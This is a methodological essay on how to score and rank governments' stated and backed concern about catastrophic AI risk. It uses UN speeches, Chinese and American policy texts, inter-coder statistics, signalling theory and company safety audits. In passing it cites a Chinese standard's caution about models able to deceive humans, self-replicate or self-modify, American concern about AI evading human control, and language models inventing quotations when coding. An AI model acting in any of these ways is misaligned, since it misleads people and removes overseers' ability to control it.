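Nearly every government gives a speech at the United Nations General Debate each September, from the same podium and within a few days of the others, which makes the speeches an attractive source for comparing governments. *Understanding State Preferences With Text As Data* (2017), which introduced a database of these speeches, describes the debate as a chance for governments to put their official positions on record. But the speeches have no formal connection to UN decisions, and governments also use them to improve their image among other states.

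The number of speakers who mention AI has risen. Digital Watch Observatory's *AI and Digital @ UNGA 78* (2023) reported that 39 speeches mentioned AI in 2023. UN News' *AI reveals world's top 3 universal concerns* describes an analysis of speeches by 178 leaders and ministers that year, so the share was probably a little over a fifth. In September 2026 the Assembly's president said that 128 delegations had addressed AI, compared with five in 2022, according to Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026). That is about two-thirds of the 194 delegations that spoke.

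He added that more delegations had spoken on AI than on climate change. The next day his own spokesperson gave preliminary figures of more than 60% for AI and nearly three-quarters for climate, according to News' *60% of leaders mention AI at UN General Assembly speech* (2026). The same article cites a separate analysis that found that 122 countries mentioned AI. The three figures for AI are close. The two accounts of climate can both be right only if they used different counting rules. One may have counted any passing mention, for example, while the other counted only substantial discussion. Neither article gives the counting rule.

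Counting mentions would still not measure fear. At the 2023 debate, Israel's prime minister warned that self-taught machines might eventually control humans, while Malta's speaker complained about deluded headlines on machines taking over. A search for "artificial intelligence" would count one mention in each speech. It could also miss the American president's remarks in 2026, because he called the technology "super intelligence", according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

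Company reports offer a useful comparison, because *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026) separates mentions of AI from mentions of AI risk. In 2025, 56.1% of the annual reports in its sample had a mention too vague to classify as adoption, risk or anything else, which made vague mentions the most common kind, while 41.2% mentioned AI as a risk. The number of reports mentioning AI as a risk grew about 23-fold from 2020 to 2025, but their share grew about 15-fold, because the sample also grew. Governments also publish more about AI every year, so a ranker should use shares or, better, look at the claims themselves.

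In 2025, Digital Watch's page *The 80th session of the UN General Assembly (UNGA 80)* listed claims, such as that AI can be very dangerous without safeguards, and named the countries that made each one. This lets readers see who said what, which a total can't show.

Even a summary written by a person can blur the categories. The online forum Just Security put several speeches from the 2024 debate under the heading of existential threats, though some of those speakers, including the Greek prime minister, were talking about disinformation and elections. These may be serious dangers to a democracy, but they belong with present harms.

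### Writing the code book

A code book prevents that kind of drift by defining in advance what counts. Faveri and Bhasin built theirs from the documents, reading all the strategies once to find recurring ideas and again to apply the finished codes. Siddiqui and colleagues adapted AGORA, an existing scheme from a research centre at Georgetown University, and added a category for dangerous capabilities. Starting from the documents makes coders less likely to overlook an idea they didn't expect. But a ranking needs categories that clearly weren't designed around one government's vocabulary, so it is better to define the harms beforehand and test the definitions on a few documents from each power.

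The dangerous capabilities category shows why the definitions need to be narrow. It covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, persuasion, autonomy and self-replication. Siddiqui and colleagues rated the overlap between American and Chinese documents in this category as moderate, the same as for bias and weak cybersecurity. They found strong overlap on transparency and reliability, and weak overlap on privacy. But the moderate rating for dangerous capabilities covers risks with very different degrees of overlap. Both countries' documents mentioned chemical and biological misuse, the American ones more often. Concern about self-replication and evading human control was much more common in the American documents, with only some evidence of it in the Chinese ones.

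The word "chemical" could also mislead a coder, because Chinese and American texts both use it, but only the American one makes a claim about mass casualties. A Chinese state-linked think tank tested models for hazardous chemicals under "content security", a category that also included gambling and pornography. The American executive order of the time addressed whether AI would make chemical weapons easier to build.

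Overlap is also a different thing from concern. Two governments that both ignore a danger overlap perfectly.

For stated concern, the unit to code is a claim, usually one or two sentences long, that connects AI with a harm. The code book should give an example and a near miss for every category. It also needs rules for a few awkward cases:

- A speaker who mentions other people's fears in order to dismiss them has not stated concern.
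- A call for regulation names no harm unless the speaker says what the rules should prevent.
- Opposition to regulation doesn't amount to a denial of danger, since a government can fear a technology and still think that controls would make things worse.
- When a passage lists several harms, the coder records each of them, and the gravest one sets the score.

### The two meanings of anquan

The common Chinese word *anquan* causes the most trouble in translation because it means both safety and security. In English, AI safety suggests accidents and loss of control, while security suggests hackers, spies or threats to the state. China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, TC260, issued requirements for generative AI services in 2024. Siddiqui and colleagues call them "safety" requirements, while Wasil and Durgin call what appears to be the same document "security" requirements, and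 both translations are correct.

In July 2024 the Chinese Communist Party's Central Committee resolved to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence", in the English version that Siddiqui and colleagues quote. A coder with separate categories for AI safety and national security would put this under AI safety. But "security" is an equally faithful translation of *anquan*. If the translator had used it, the same coder would have put the statement under national security, and China would have one fewer official statement on AI safety. The sentence doesn't show which meaning the committee intended, and it may have intended both.

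The best solution is to leave *anquan* untranslated on the coding sheet and code only the harm that the passage names. The Central Committee's sentence names none, so it scores nothing for gravity in either translation. The TC260 standard is easier to code because its passages are specific. Under one, providers should treat with caution any model able to "deceive humans, self-replicate, or self-modify", which is plainly about loss of control. Another lists content that incites subversion of state power among the main *anquan* risks. This second passage is about political censorship, but a keyword search for "AI safety risks" in a translated text would count it together with the first.

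The standard also shows why researchers should save and date every version of a document. Siddiqui and colleagues found that a 2024 version mentioned the use of AI to create chemical or biological weapons, and that the committee removed this from a later draft. A researcher who downloaded only the later draft would miss the warning.

### Two coders and Cohen's kappa

Two people should code every passage without seeing each other's answers. Suppose they read 100 passages and mark the ones that name a catastrophic risk. Coder A marks 40 and coder B marks 30, including 25 that A also marked.

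| | B marks | B does not mark | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A marks | 25 | 15 | 40 |
| A does not mark | 5 | 55 | 60 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

They agree on 25 + 55 = 80 passages, so their agreement is 0.80. Some of that is luck. If A marked 40% of passages at random and B marked 30%, they would both mark 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.12 of them and both skip 0.60 × 0.70 = 0.42, so they would agree on 0.54 without reading a word. Cohen's kappa, a statistic named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the coders filled:

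kappa = (0.80 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54) = 0.26 / 0.46 ≈ 0.57

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. By a common rule of thumb, 0.57 is moderate. That may be enough to describe a broad trend across hundreds of documents, but it is a weak basis for a ranking in which one passage can move a government up a level.

Kappa is most useful when coders are counting something rare, such as official warnings of catastrophe. If each coder marks only five passages out of 100, and three of those are the same, they agree on 96 passages. But chance agreement is now 0.905, so kappa is about 0.58, hardly better than before. A coder who marked nothing would agree with A on 95 passages and get a kappa of zero.

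The table also helps explain why the coders disagree. A marked 15 passages that B skipped, and B marked only five that A skipped, so A is probably reading the definition more loosely. Perhaps A counts any large cyberattack as catastrophic, while B requires a threat to life. The coders should calculate kappa before they discuss their differences, then clarify the rule and code a fresh batch. When the categories run in order from mild to grave, a weighted kappa is better because it counts a disagreement between "none" and "loss of control" as more serious than one between neighbouring levels.

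Siddiqui and colleagues chose not to calculate any such figure. They argued that this kind of coding involves interpretation, and relied instead on expertise, team review of doubtful cases and an editor's spot checks. Two authors separately judged how far the countries overlapped on each topic, then discussed any disagreements until they reached a consensus. Discussion is a good way to settle hard cases, but without a figure for agreement beforehand, outsiders can't tell how many there were. It also gives an advantage to the more senior or more stubborn colleague. A third reader who sees the passage but not the names of the first two coders is a sensible tiebreaker.

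A high kappa shows only that two people applied the rules in the same way. They could share a mistaken translation or a low opinion of the same government. Publishing the coded passages helps guard against this. Faveri and Bhasin copied the exact wording behind each code into a spreadsheet next to the code. A ranking could publish a similar spreadsheet that also includes the original-language text, a translation, the date, the speaker, the audience and both coders' first answers. A critic who thinks China or the United States was scored unfairly could then cite the specific entry they dispute.

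### Coding with language models

A language model can read thousands of pages in the time a person needs for one strategy document. *Using ChatGPT for Thematic Analysis* (2024) reports a pilot in which the chatbot identified themes in UN documents on AI and supplied a quotation for each. It filed one document, a British letter of July 2023, under AI in peacekeeping. The paper concludes that the model effectively captured how discussion of AI at the UN had changed. But identifying a theme is easier than judging whether a minister has warned of mass casualties or just used a strong adjective. The successes and failures of 2024 models are also a poor guide to how current models would perform.

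Researchers check a language model much as they would a human coder. They code a random sample by hand, with some extra passages from the rarest categories. They use one part of the sample to improve the instructions and keep the rest hidden, then calculate kappa between the model's codes and the human codes on the hidden part. If kappa is 0.80 between two human coders but 0.55 between the model and those coders, the model isn't ready to code on its own. Each language needs a separate test, since a model that codes British speeches well may still code Chinese regulations badly.

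Models can also invent or tidy up quotations, so a simple program should confirm that every quoted passage occurs in the source. A person should read some of the documents in which the model found nothing, because otherwise nobody will notice warnings the model missed. Companies update their models, so the researchers should record the exact version and run part of the job twice to see whether the codes change.

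Seven or so governments produce few enough important documents for people to read them. Iluobe and Selvan considered automated methods for their collection of African speeches but decided it was too small and too varied. A model is most useful for searching the many minor documents for passages that a person should look at.

### The three lines for stated concern

Once the passages are coded, the scorer can fill in the first half of the scoring sheet. Each line is scored from 0 to 3.

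| Score | S1: gravest harm named | S2: authority of its source | S3: persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | Withdrawn, or contradicted at equal rank |
| 1 | Present harms | Advisers or an agency | Said once |
| 2 | Mass-casualty misuse | A ministry or national strategy | Repeated in two separate years |
| 3 | Loss of control or human survival | Head of government or a law | Repeated over two years and in the past twelve months, uncontradicted |

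Whether the government means what it says is a separate question, and none of these lines tries to answer it.

A few real passages illustrate the first two lines. The American and Chinese examples come from speeches quoted in Surasky's (2024) blog post on that year's General Debate, and the others come from sources already mentioned. Each score applies to a single passage, not to a country.

| Passage | Speaker | Quoted by | S1 | S2 |
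|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risks "from deepfakes to disinformation to novel pathogens to bioweapons" | President Biden, 2024 | Surasky | 2 | 3 |
| "Putting equal emphasis on development and security" | Foreign minister Wang Yi, 2024 | Surasky | 0 | 0 |
| Caution about models that can "deceive humans, self-replicate, or self-modify" | TC260, 2024 | Wasil and Durgin | 3 | 1 |
| AI would deepen inequality "unless we are properly prepared for it" | President Lee Jae Myung, 2026 | Xinhua | 1 | 3 |

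Wang Yi's passage gets 0 for authority despite his rank because it names no harm. S1 puts all ordinary social harms, present or future, at level 1, so Lee's remarks on inequality get level 1 even though they were partly about the future. Heads of state and the leader of China's ruling party count as heads of government. A joint text takes the rank of the people who agreed to it, so the Seoul Ministerial Statement gets 2 for authority.

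S3 depends on the date of scoring. For a ranking dated December 2026, the past twelve months begin in December 2025, so a government whose last warning came in 2024 can't score 3, however often it had repeated that warning. Only a speaker of equal or higher rank can cancel a statement. A minister who mocks the idea of loss of control doesn't cancel a president's warning about it, but a new president who mocks it lowers the score to 0. TC260 withdrew its own warning about chemical and biological weapons when it deleted them from its later draft, but the same warning in a ministry's strategy would still stand.

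S2 and S3 are both scored on the statement that earned the S1 score, so a further warning can lower a government's total. For example, a government whose president has warned about biological weapons gets 2 for gravity and 3 for authority. If one of its agencies then warns about loss of control, gravity rises to 3 but authority falls to 1, a net loss of one point. When this happens, scorers should record the president's statement next to the agency's so that readers can decide which is more informative.

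## Judging how much a statement reveals

A high score for stated concern shows that a government has repeatedly and authoritatively warned of a grave danger. Officials can give such warnings without being worried, or stay quiet when they are. Analysts therefore have to infer concern, which they can do more confidently when a government accepts a disadvantage that an unworried one would probably have refused.

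### Why words and concern come apart

A government that is behind in AI gains if the leading countries slow down, so it has a reason to warn of disaster whether or not it expects one. Warnings can also bring influence, since the host of a summit on AI danger gets a say in the rules, and they can please voters who already distrust the technology. In *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, a paper from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, Camp and Bachman (2025) suspect that China has a similar motive for preferring the United Nations as overseer of AI, probably to stop Washington from controlling global safety standards alone. They may be right, but a government that truly feared AI and distrusted Washington would also ask for UN oversight.

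Other pressures push governments to say less than they think. According to Chatham House, industry lobbying, fear of an American backlash and worry about growth have moved the European Union from safety towards "competitiveness". Britain's government promised AI regulation and then focused on attracting American investment. Middle powers that need foreign models are less willing to adopt strict rules because they worry about losing access. A minister who tells investors that people might lose control of AI also looks weak if the government has no plan for it. Officials in all these places could be as afraid of AI as before, even if they say less about it.

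A worried government may even race. Chatham House describes superintelligence as a prize that would give the winner an advantage no rival could match, and losing the race for it as an existential risk. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, explains the logic, which political scientists call the security dilemma. Whether a state would rather cooperate with a restrained rival or exploit it, the worst outcome is to hold back alone, so it will race if it expects the rival to race. An outsider therefore can't tell from this conduct whether a government is frightened or greedy.

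Officials may also say little about AI risk because they don't believe in it. If Anyone Builds It's web page *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?* describes visits to Washington by campaigners who argue that superintelligence would probably kill everyone. They often met policymakers who assumed that the companies had their systems under control. The page also relays an adviser's impression, from June 2025, that Congress mostly didn't believe the companies were really working on superintelligence. These anecdotes come from people with a cause and predate the events of 2026, but they are still a reason not to assume that every quiet official is privately worried.

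### One government, many offices

A national AI strategy contains whatever wording the offices involved could all accept, so it may be milder than the most worried of them wanted and stronger than the least worried would have written. At the first official talks on AI between the United States and China, held in Geneva in May 2024, the American officials came from the National Security Council and the State and Commerce Departments. According to Camp and Bachman, China sent five government bodies, including its internet regulator and its economic planning commission, as well as the Communist Party's foreign affairs office. A planning commission with growth targets and a regulator with censorship duties are unlikely to worry about the same things.

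A state's aims can also change, because new people take office and the people already there change their minds. Patell and Guest (2026) call this the "type shift" problem in *Demonstrating Restraint*, which asks how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to destroy them. They point out that standard models of signalling assume a state's aims are fixed. The same problem affected the Beijing safety index, which ranked the United States first based on the previous administration's record.

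Intelligence agencies may have told a president in a classified assessment that a model is or isn't dangerous, and outsiders won't know. Private assurances between governments also reveal little, even when they leak. Patell and Guest treat such assurances as a standard example of cheap talk, although they think that officials who stress the same goals over years of meetings do give rivals some evidence.

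### Cheap talk and costly signals

Cheap talk is a statement whose speaker loses nothing if it is insincere. Whether it informs the listener depends largely on whether the two want some of the same things. Economists have sometimes treated cheap talk as generally effective and sometimes as never credible, views that Farrell and Rabin (1996) both reject in *Cheap Talk*. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare explain that a "babbling" outcome, in which the words carry no information, is always possible. In some games it is the only possible outcome, for example when the speaker wants the same response whatever the truth is.

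How much a statement reveals depends partly on its audience. A government that tells a close ally about an alarming test result has little reason to lie, because both want to avoid an accident. The same government would want its main rival to slow down whether or not AI is dangerous, so a warning to the rival is weaker evidence of real concern.

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) describes two kinds of costly signal that leaders can use to make a threat or promise believable. They can tie their hands, for example by making a public commitment that voters will punish them for breaking, or they can sink costs by spending money up front, for example to mobilise troops. *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (Reiter 2025) traces the idea of tied hands to the economist Thomas Schelling in the 1950s. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and on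 average they do better by tying their hands, even though this creates a greater risk of war.

Fearon acknowledged that the reasoning that rules out bluffing in his model doesn't seem to hold in every real case. Slantchev (2005) offered one reason in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*. Mobilising troops costs money whatever happens and improves the chance of winning a war, so it both sinks costs and ties hands. Once a model includes both effects, bluffing becomes possible again.

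In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020), Quek extended Fearon's two kinds of signal by asking when the sender incurs the cost and whether the cost depends on what the sender does later. Each question has two answers, which gives four kinds of signal. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner applied these to AI in a 2023 brief for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

| Kind | When the sender pays | Does the cost depend on later conduct? | AI policy example from CSET |
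|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, only a sender who backs down pays | A public commitment to test and evaluate AI models |
| Sunk costs | Now | No | Large investments in testing facilities |
| Instalment costs | Later | No | Tools that account for the use of AI chips in data centres |
| Reducible costs | Now | Yes, a sender who follows through recovers some of the cost | Investment in more interpretable AI models |

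Reducible costs are the least intuitive. Quek's example is a government that builds bomb shelters for civilians. The shelters are expensive, but they reduce the losses from a war for a government that really means to fight. Money spent on interpretable models, whose inner workings people can inspect, may work similarly. A government gets more value from that money if it later inspects the models than if it never intended to.

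CSET defines a costly signal as one whose sender would lose something by backing down. That definition fits tied hands well, but it doesn't fit sunk costs, which are lost whether or not the sender backs down. Yoder's test is more useful for a ranking. It requires a signal to be costly for a dishonest sender, though an honest one may give up little by sending it. For AI, this means estimating how much a government that wasn't worried about the risk would have given up by taking the same action.

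Even large costs can fail this test. Patell and Guest argue that a state planning to dominate its rivals would readily accept the same sunk costs as a peaceful one, because it gains even more from being trusted. Similarly, a government that badly wants its competitors to slow down might build an impressive testing centre just to make its warnings persuasive.

In Quek's experiments, small costs did little to persuade people. He told 1,707 American adults about a Country X that threatened Country Z with war over a piece of territory. He varied the type of signal and set its cost at 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale, then asked how likely X was to carry out the threat. For sunk, tied-hands and instalment costs, a cost of 10 made the threat more convincing than a cost of 0, but a cost of 2 did not. Only reducible costs made it more convincing at both levels. The scenario was a threat of war between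 imaginary countries, and the results show what people believe, which may differ from what is true.

Public promises may also bind leaders less than the tied-hands theory assumes. Quek cites the historian Marc Trachtenberg, who studied a dozen crises between great powers and found little evidence that fear of an angry domestic audience was crucial in any of them. If leaders seldom suffer for breaking promises about war, they will probably suffer even less for dropping a promise to test AI models, which few voters will remember.

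### A worked example with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule shows how far a piece of evidence should change a probability. Suppose an analyst starts out thinking there is a 0.5 chance that a government is seriously concerned about catastrophic risk, and the government then signs a declaration about it. Perhaps 95% of concerned governments would sign. But signing is cheap and refusing is awkward, so perhaps 80% of unconcerned governments would sign as well. The new probability is the share of signatures that come from concerned governments:

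(0.95 × 0.5) / (0.95 × 0.5 + 0.80 × 0.5) = 0.475 / 0.875 ≈ 0.54

The signature has barely changed anything. Now suppose that the government instead accepts a costly duty, such as a law that delays its own companies' models until they pass safety tests. Perhaps only 40% of concerned governments would do this, because the others fear falling behind, and 5% of unconcerned ones:

(0.40 × 0.5) / (0.40 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.5) = 0.20 / 0.225 ≈ 0.89

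All these inputs are invented, including the starting probability. Nobody has a sample of governments whose real concern is known, so nobody can measure the percentages. But an analyst can change them and see which conclusions still hold.

| Change to the inputs | After a signature | After a costly duty |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.54 | 0.89 |
| Starting probability of 0.2 | 0.23 | 0.67 |
| Starting probability of 0.8 | 0.83 | 0.97 |
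| 50% of unconcerned governments would sign | 0.66 | 0.89 |
| 20% of unconcerned governments would accept the duty | 0.54 | 0.67 |

The duty remains the stronger evidence in every row, though in the last two its strength depends on how rare such duties are among unconcerned governments. The strength of each piece of evidence depends on the ratio between the two percentages, which is 0.95 / 0.80, or about 1.2, for the signature and 0.40 / 0.05, or 8, for the duty. It would take about twelve signatures to match one duty, and only if each were independent evidence. But a government that signs one declaration to be polite will sign the next for the same reason, so even twelve signatures would fall well short.

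The rule also works for things that governments don't do. With the original inputs, a refusal to sign lowers the probability of concern from 0.5 to 0.20, because unconcerned governments refuse four times as often as concerned ones. The absence of a costly duty lowers it only to 0.39, since most concerned governments wouldn't have accepted one either. The analyst has to choose percentages for each text, though, because a government may refuse out of concern if it finds the text too weak, as Britain did at Paris.

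### When a government pays for another reason

The strongest reason to doubt that burdensome duties reveal concern is that a government may accept them for reasons unrelated to catastrophe. A government that censors would like developers to submit their models for inspection. One with an industrial policy might build a national testing centre to help local companies sell their products, and a protectionist one might welcome safety rules that foreign companies find hard to meet. If such motives led 30% of unconcerned governments to accept the duty instead of 5%, acceptance would raise the probability that a government is concerned only to 0.57. Accepting the duty would then reveal hardly more than a signature does, even though the duty would be as burdensome as before.

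Yoder identifies the same difficulty in diplomacy generally. Observers often can't tell which issue motivates a cooperative act, and a state with hostile aims has an incentive to pretend that the act concerns the issue those observers care about most.

Analysts can look for evidence that separates the motives:

- What developers have to test for. A test of whether a model helps people make pathogens points to fear of catastrophe, while a test for banned political opinions points to censorship.
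- Who bears the cost. A protectionist would exempt domestic companies, or write rules they already meet.
- What the regulator enforces. Officials may have broad powers over dangerous models and use them only against forbidden content.
- Whether the other motive would have led to the opposite decision. A government that is promoting a national AI company has every commercial reason to let it release a new model. If it delays the model anyway, industrial policy can't explain the delay.

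The last kind of evidence is the most informative, and it can often be found in lobbying records. Chatham House notes that France and Germany, citing competitiveness, successfully pressed for weaker requirements on foundation models in the EU's AI Act. Any requirements that survived that campaign are stronger evidence of concern than requirements that nobody resisted.

It is hard to tell whether export controls on advanced chips reflect concern about AI risk, even though they sacrifice some of American chip companies' sales. Camp and Bachman describe the controls as an attempt to curb China's access to advanced AI technology, and an American government with no fear of AI would have that motive too.

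Refusals can be just as ambiguous. China declined to join an American-led declaration on military AI in November 2023 and didn't publicly explain why. Camp and Bachman suggest it may not have wanted to limit its military options. A year later, President Xi agreed with President Biden that AI should not control nuclear weapons, so indifference to the dangers of military AI probably doesn't explain the refusal.

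A published reason makes the analyst's job easier, because critics can check it against what the government does next. *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules*, a 2026 article from the American law firm Spencer Fane, describes controls that the Commerce Department imposed on Anthropic's frontier models and later lifted by letter. The department kept the right to restore them but set no criteria for doing so. Such controls could come from fear of a model or from a dispute with one company, so an analyst would need to know the department's reasons before counting them as a sacrifice made because of AI risk.

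### The three lines for backing

The second half of the scoring sheet records what a government does about the danger it names. Each line is scored from 0 to 3, as with stated concern.

| Score | B1: duties on frontier developers | B2: public capacity | B3: cost accepted because of AI risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | No body | None |
| 1 | Voluntary | A body without budget or model access | Money |
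| 2 | In law | A funded body | A duty its own firms opposed |
| 3 | Enforced | A funded body that tests models before release and publishes | A delay or forgone capability |

A measure counts only if it deals, at least in part, with the gravest harm the government has named. If a president has warned about biological weapons, a law on labelling AI-generated pictures doesn't count. A government that has named only present harms could score well with the same law, so readers should always look at S1 alongside these lines. If a government has named no harm, scorers should count its measures against catastrophic risk, so that governments that say little but act can still show concern. Scorers should count only measures in force on the date of the ranking, which excludes revoked orders.

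For B1, a law counts as enforced once a regulator has applied it to a named developer. A law that has passed earns 2 even if its duties start later, but scorers should record the start date. A voluntary code that helps companies comply with a law doesn't add a point to the law's score.

For B2, a body moves from 1 to 2 when it gets its own budget, even if no developer has given it a model to test. A body that tests models with borrowed staff and no budget stays at 1. The sheet sets no minimum budget, because any figure would be arbitrary. Britain committed £100 million over two years to its institute in 2023, which Chatham House says is less than the major private labs spend in a week. IFP, an American think tank, wants Congress to give the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation at least $84 million a year.

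Funding alone doesn't raise a body's score to 3. Chatham House found that most regulators depend on what developers report about themselves or on voluntary access to their models, which a company can withdraw. A body that tests models before release but keeps every result secret also stays at 2, because outsiders can't see its work to score it.

B3 depends most on motive, so scorers should apply the checks for other motives here before awarding any points. Money spent on a safety institute earns 1, even though the same institute also scores under B2. For a 2, scorers need public evidence that the government's own companies opposed the duty, such as a consultation response or an open letter. Complaints from foreign companies don't count, because a protectionist government would welcome them. A 2 requires less sacrifice from some powers than from others. Critics of the EU's rules say it has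 little "skin in the game", as Chatham House puts it, because it has few frontier companies to burden. The same duty would be a greater burden for the United States or China, and the sheet doesn't adjust for that.

A government can score 3 only if it causes the delay or gives up the capability itself. A company's decision to postpone its own model doesn't count toward its government's score, and neither does a government's promise to give up something it never planned to do. For example, the United States had already committed in 2022 to keeping humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, so it gave up nothing new when Biden and Xi agreed to this in 2024. Without evidence that China had been planning to hand such decisions to AI, scorers should treat the agreement as a statement and not as a forgone capability.

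## Using audits by outsiders

Most of the evidence on what governments and companies do about AI risk comes from those same governments and companies. In a third-party audit, outsiders can check whether ministries obeyed an order, what developers publish about their models, and how a model behaves when somebody tries to misuse it, but not how worried officials are. Audits therefore help mainly with the backing half of the scoring sheet, and only when they concern the government.

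### Audits of governments

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, has published a series of reports on the government's AI policy. In December 2023 GAO recommended that twelve agencies fully meet AI requirements that already applied to them, such as planning yearly updates to their inventories of AI systems. Of the 19 agencies that received recommendations, ten agreed, three agreed in part, four took no position and one disagreed. The White House budget office accepted one recommendation and rejected another.

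Some agencies hadn't known that they had duties. GAO wanted the White House science office to tell agencies when it classed them as regulators of AI. According to FedScoop's *OSTP, GAO still differ on informing agencies of implementing status on AI*, the office disagreed, pointing out that an executive order from Donald Trump's first term did not require it to pass on that information. Anyone counting rules on the books would still have credited the government with those duties.

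The next audit was much more favorable. Government Executive (2024) reported that federal agencies had fully met 13 requirements in President Biden's October 2023 order on AI, all due by the end of March 2024. GAO had read the agencies' documents, interviewed officials and sent them a draft for comment. The 13 requirements covered guidance on managing AI, hiring specialists and coordinating policy across government. The agencies could have met all of them without testing a single model for dangerous capabilities, so the perfect result doesn't prove that the Biden administration acted on its warnings about AI. The order is also no longer in force, so the result adds nothing to a score dated December 2026.

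Later reports also concentrate on the government as a user of AI. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists 94 federal requirements with government-wide effects and ten oversight or advisory groups, but the list doesn't show whether agencies fulfilled the requirements. One requirement is that the General Services Administration set up a centre of excellence for AI. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) covers how agencies buy AI and what they could learn from past purchases. This is normal work for an auditor of public spending, and it has little to do with catastrophic risk.

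The European Court of Auditors and Britain's National Audit Office are the equivalent bodies for the EU and the UK. Scorers should again check whether their reports, and those of parliamentary committees, examined any promise about catastrophic risk or only promises about computers in government offices. If an auditor found, for example, that a government had announced a budget for its AI safety institute and never paid it, the score for public capacity (B2) would fall from 2 to 1.

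### Grading the companies

Audits of companies contain much more about dangerous AI, so it is tempting to use them as evidence about the companies' home countries. The best known is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology. It assesses nine developers on 37 indicators in six domains, using evidence up to 3 June 2026.

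The institute's staff collected public documents, benchmark results and press reports, and sent each company a survey of 35 questions. Seven outside experts then graded the domains that matched their expertise. They judged companies against absolute standards and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades for each domain, then averaged the domain scores, using a scale on which an A+ is worth 4.3 points and an F is worth 0.

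| Company | Headquarters | Overall grade and score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | United States | C (2.28) | C+ | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | Britain (American owner) | C (2.01) | C+ | C | D |
| Meta | United States | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | F |
| Z.ai | China | D- (0.88) | F | C- | F |
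| Alibaba Cloud | China | D- (0.87) | F | C- | F |
| xAI | United States | F (0.65) | D- | F | F |
| DeepSeek | China | F (0.47) | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | France | F (0.33) | F | F | F |

The three companies that failed overall come from three different jurisdictions. None of them returned the survey, and neither did Alibaba Cloud. The panel therefore had less material on these four, and answering the survey was itself one of the indicators. The institute acknowledges that it is hard to distinguish a company with poor safety practices from one that doesn't publish its practices, and that it can't independently verify what companies claim. The failing grades may be fully deserved, but they partly reflect how little the companies disclosed.

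The panel had a briefing on Chinese regulation so that reviewers would not judge Chinese firms by American and European habits of voluntary disclosure. The institute commented that the ratings of all three Chinese companies largely reflect the regulations they work under rather than their own leadership on safety. The grades fit that explanation, since Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud did best on current harms, which Chinese law regulates, and failed risk assessment. Asia Financial's *Chinese Firms Fare Worst As Study Finds AI Majors Fail Safety Test* quotes a similar remark from the winter 2025 edition, which credited binding rules on content labelling and incident reporting with giving Chinese firms "stronger baseline accountability for some indicators" than Western ones. But the current harms domain also relies heavily on benchmarks, so good engineering could explain part of the result.

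### 857 Chinese releases

SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, used a narrower and more mechanical method. It looked for published safety results for 857 models that nine Chinese developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. Reuters reported the findings in October, and The Indian Express carried the story as *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. Only 31 releases had a result that readers could match to the specific model, and for nine of them (1.1% of the total) the result was available at or before launch. The researchers found no safety disclosure of any kind for 813 releases. The other 13 presumably had some safety information but no matching result.

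The low percentage depends partly on the counting rules. According to Arab 48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026), the sample combined 741 product models with 116 research models. SemiAnalysis accepted a figure or a substantive finding about matters such as harmful output, privacy or dangerous capabilities, but not general assurances, so DeepSeek's public statement that it runs safety evaluations and attack tests didn't count. A result for a main model also didn't count for its other sizes and versions, so a developer that released one model in six sizes and published thorough tests of the largest would score one out of six. SemiAnalysis warned against ranking the companies by their percentages, because they name and divide their models differently.

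The review also goes back to 2021, and a total for almost six years can't show whether disclosure has recently improved. It measured only publication, and the companies may have tested their models privately, as Baptista makes clear in *Selon un rapport, les développeurs chinois d'IA ne publient les résultats*, the French version of the Reuters story.

The review gave no comparable figure for American developers, so it can't support the claim that American companies disclose more often. They may well do so, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety reports or model cards for some major launches. But a count under the same rules would also include American companies' small models and minor updates.

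Another finding is that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests covering cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks together. This finding doesn't depend on how many sizes a model comes in, and it is more informative than the 3.6% for a ranking concerned with catastrophe.

### From a company to its state

The Beijing safety index counted company grades toward national scores. Doing the same with the 2026 grades, and treating Google DeepMind as British, gives Britain 2.01, the United States an average of 1.73, China 0.74 and the European Union 0.33. The European Union has the most comprehensive AI law of the four but scores lowest, a mismatch the Future of Life Institute calls "European dissonance".

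One reason for the mismatch is that Europe's figure is the grade of a single company, from a sample the institute chose partly to include at least one firm from each of three continents. Another is that a government can worry about a danger that its leading company doesn't take seriously. According to the institute, Mistral's leaders play down frontier risk and at times dismiss it.

The AI Act also applies outside Europe, which makes the comparison less clear. The institute notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller safety frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. The American companies' grades may therefore be partly due to the EU's law, or to California's, which the panel's briefing also covered.

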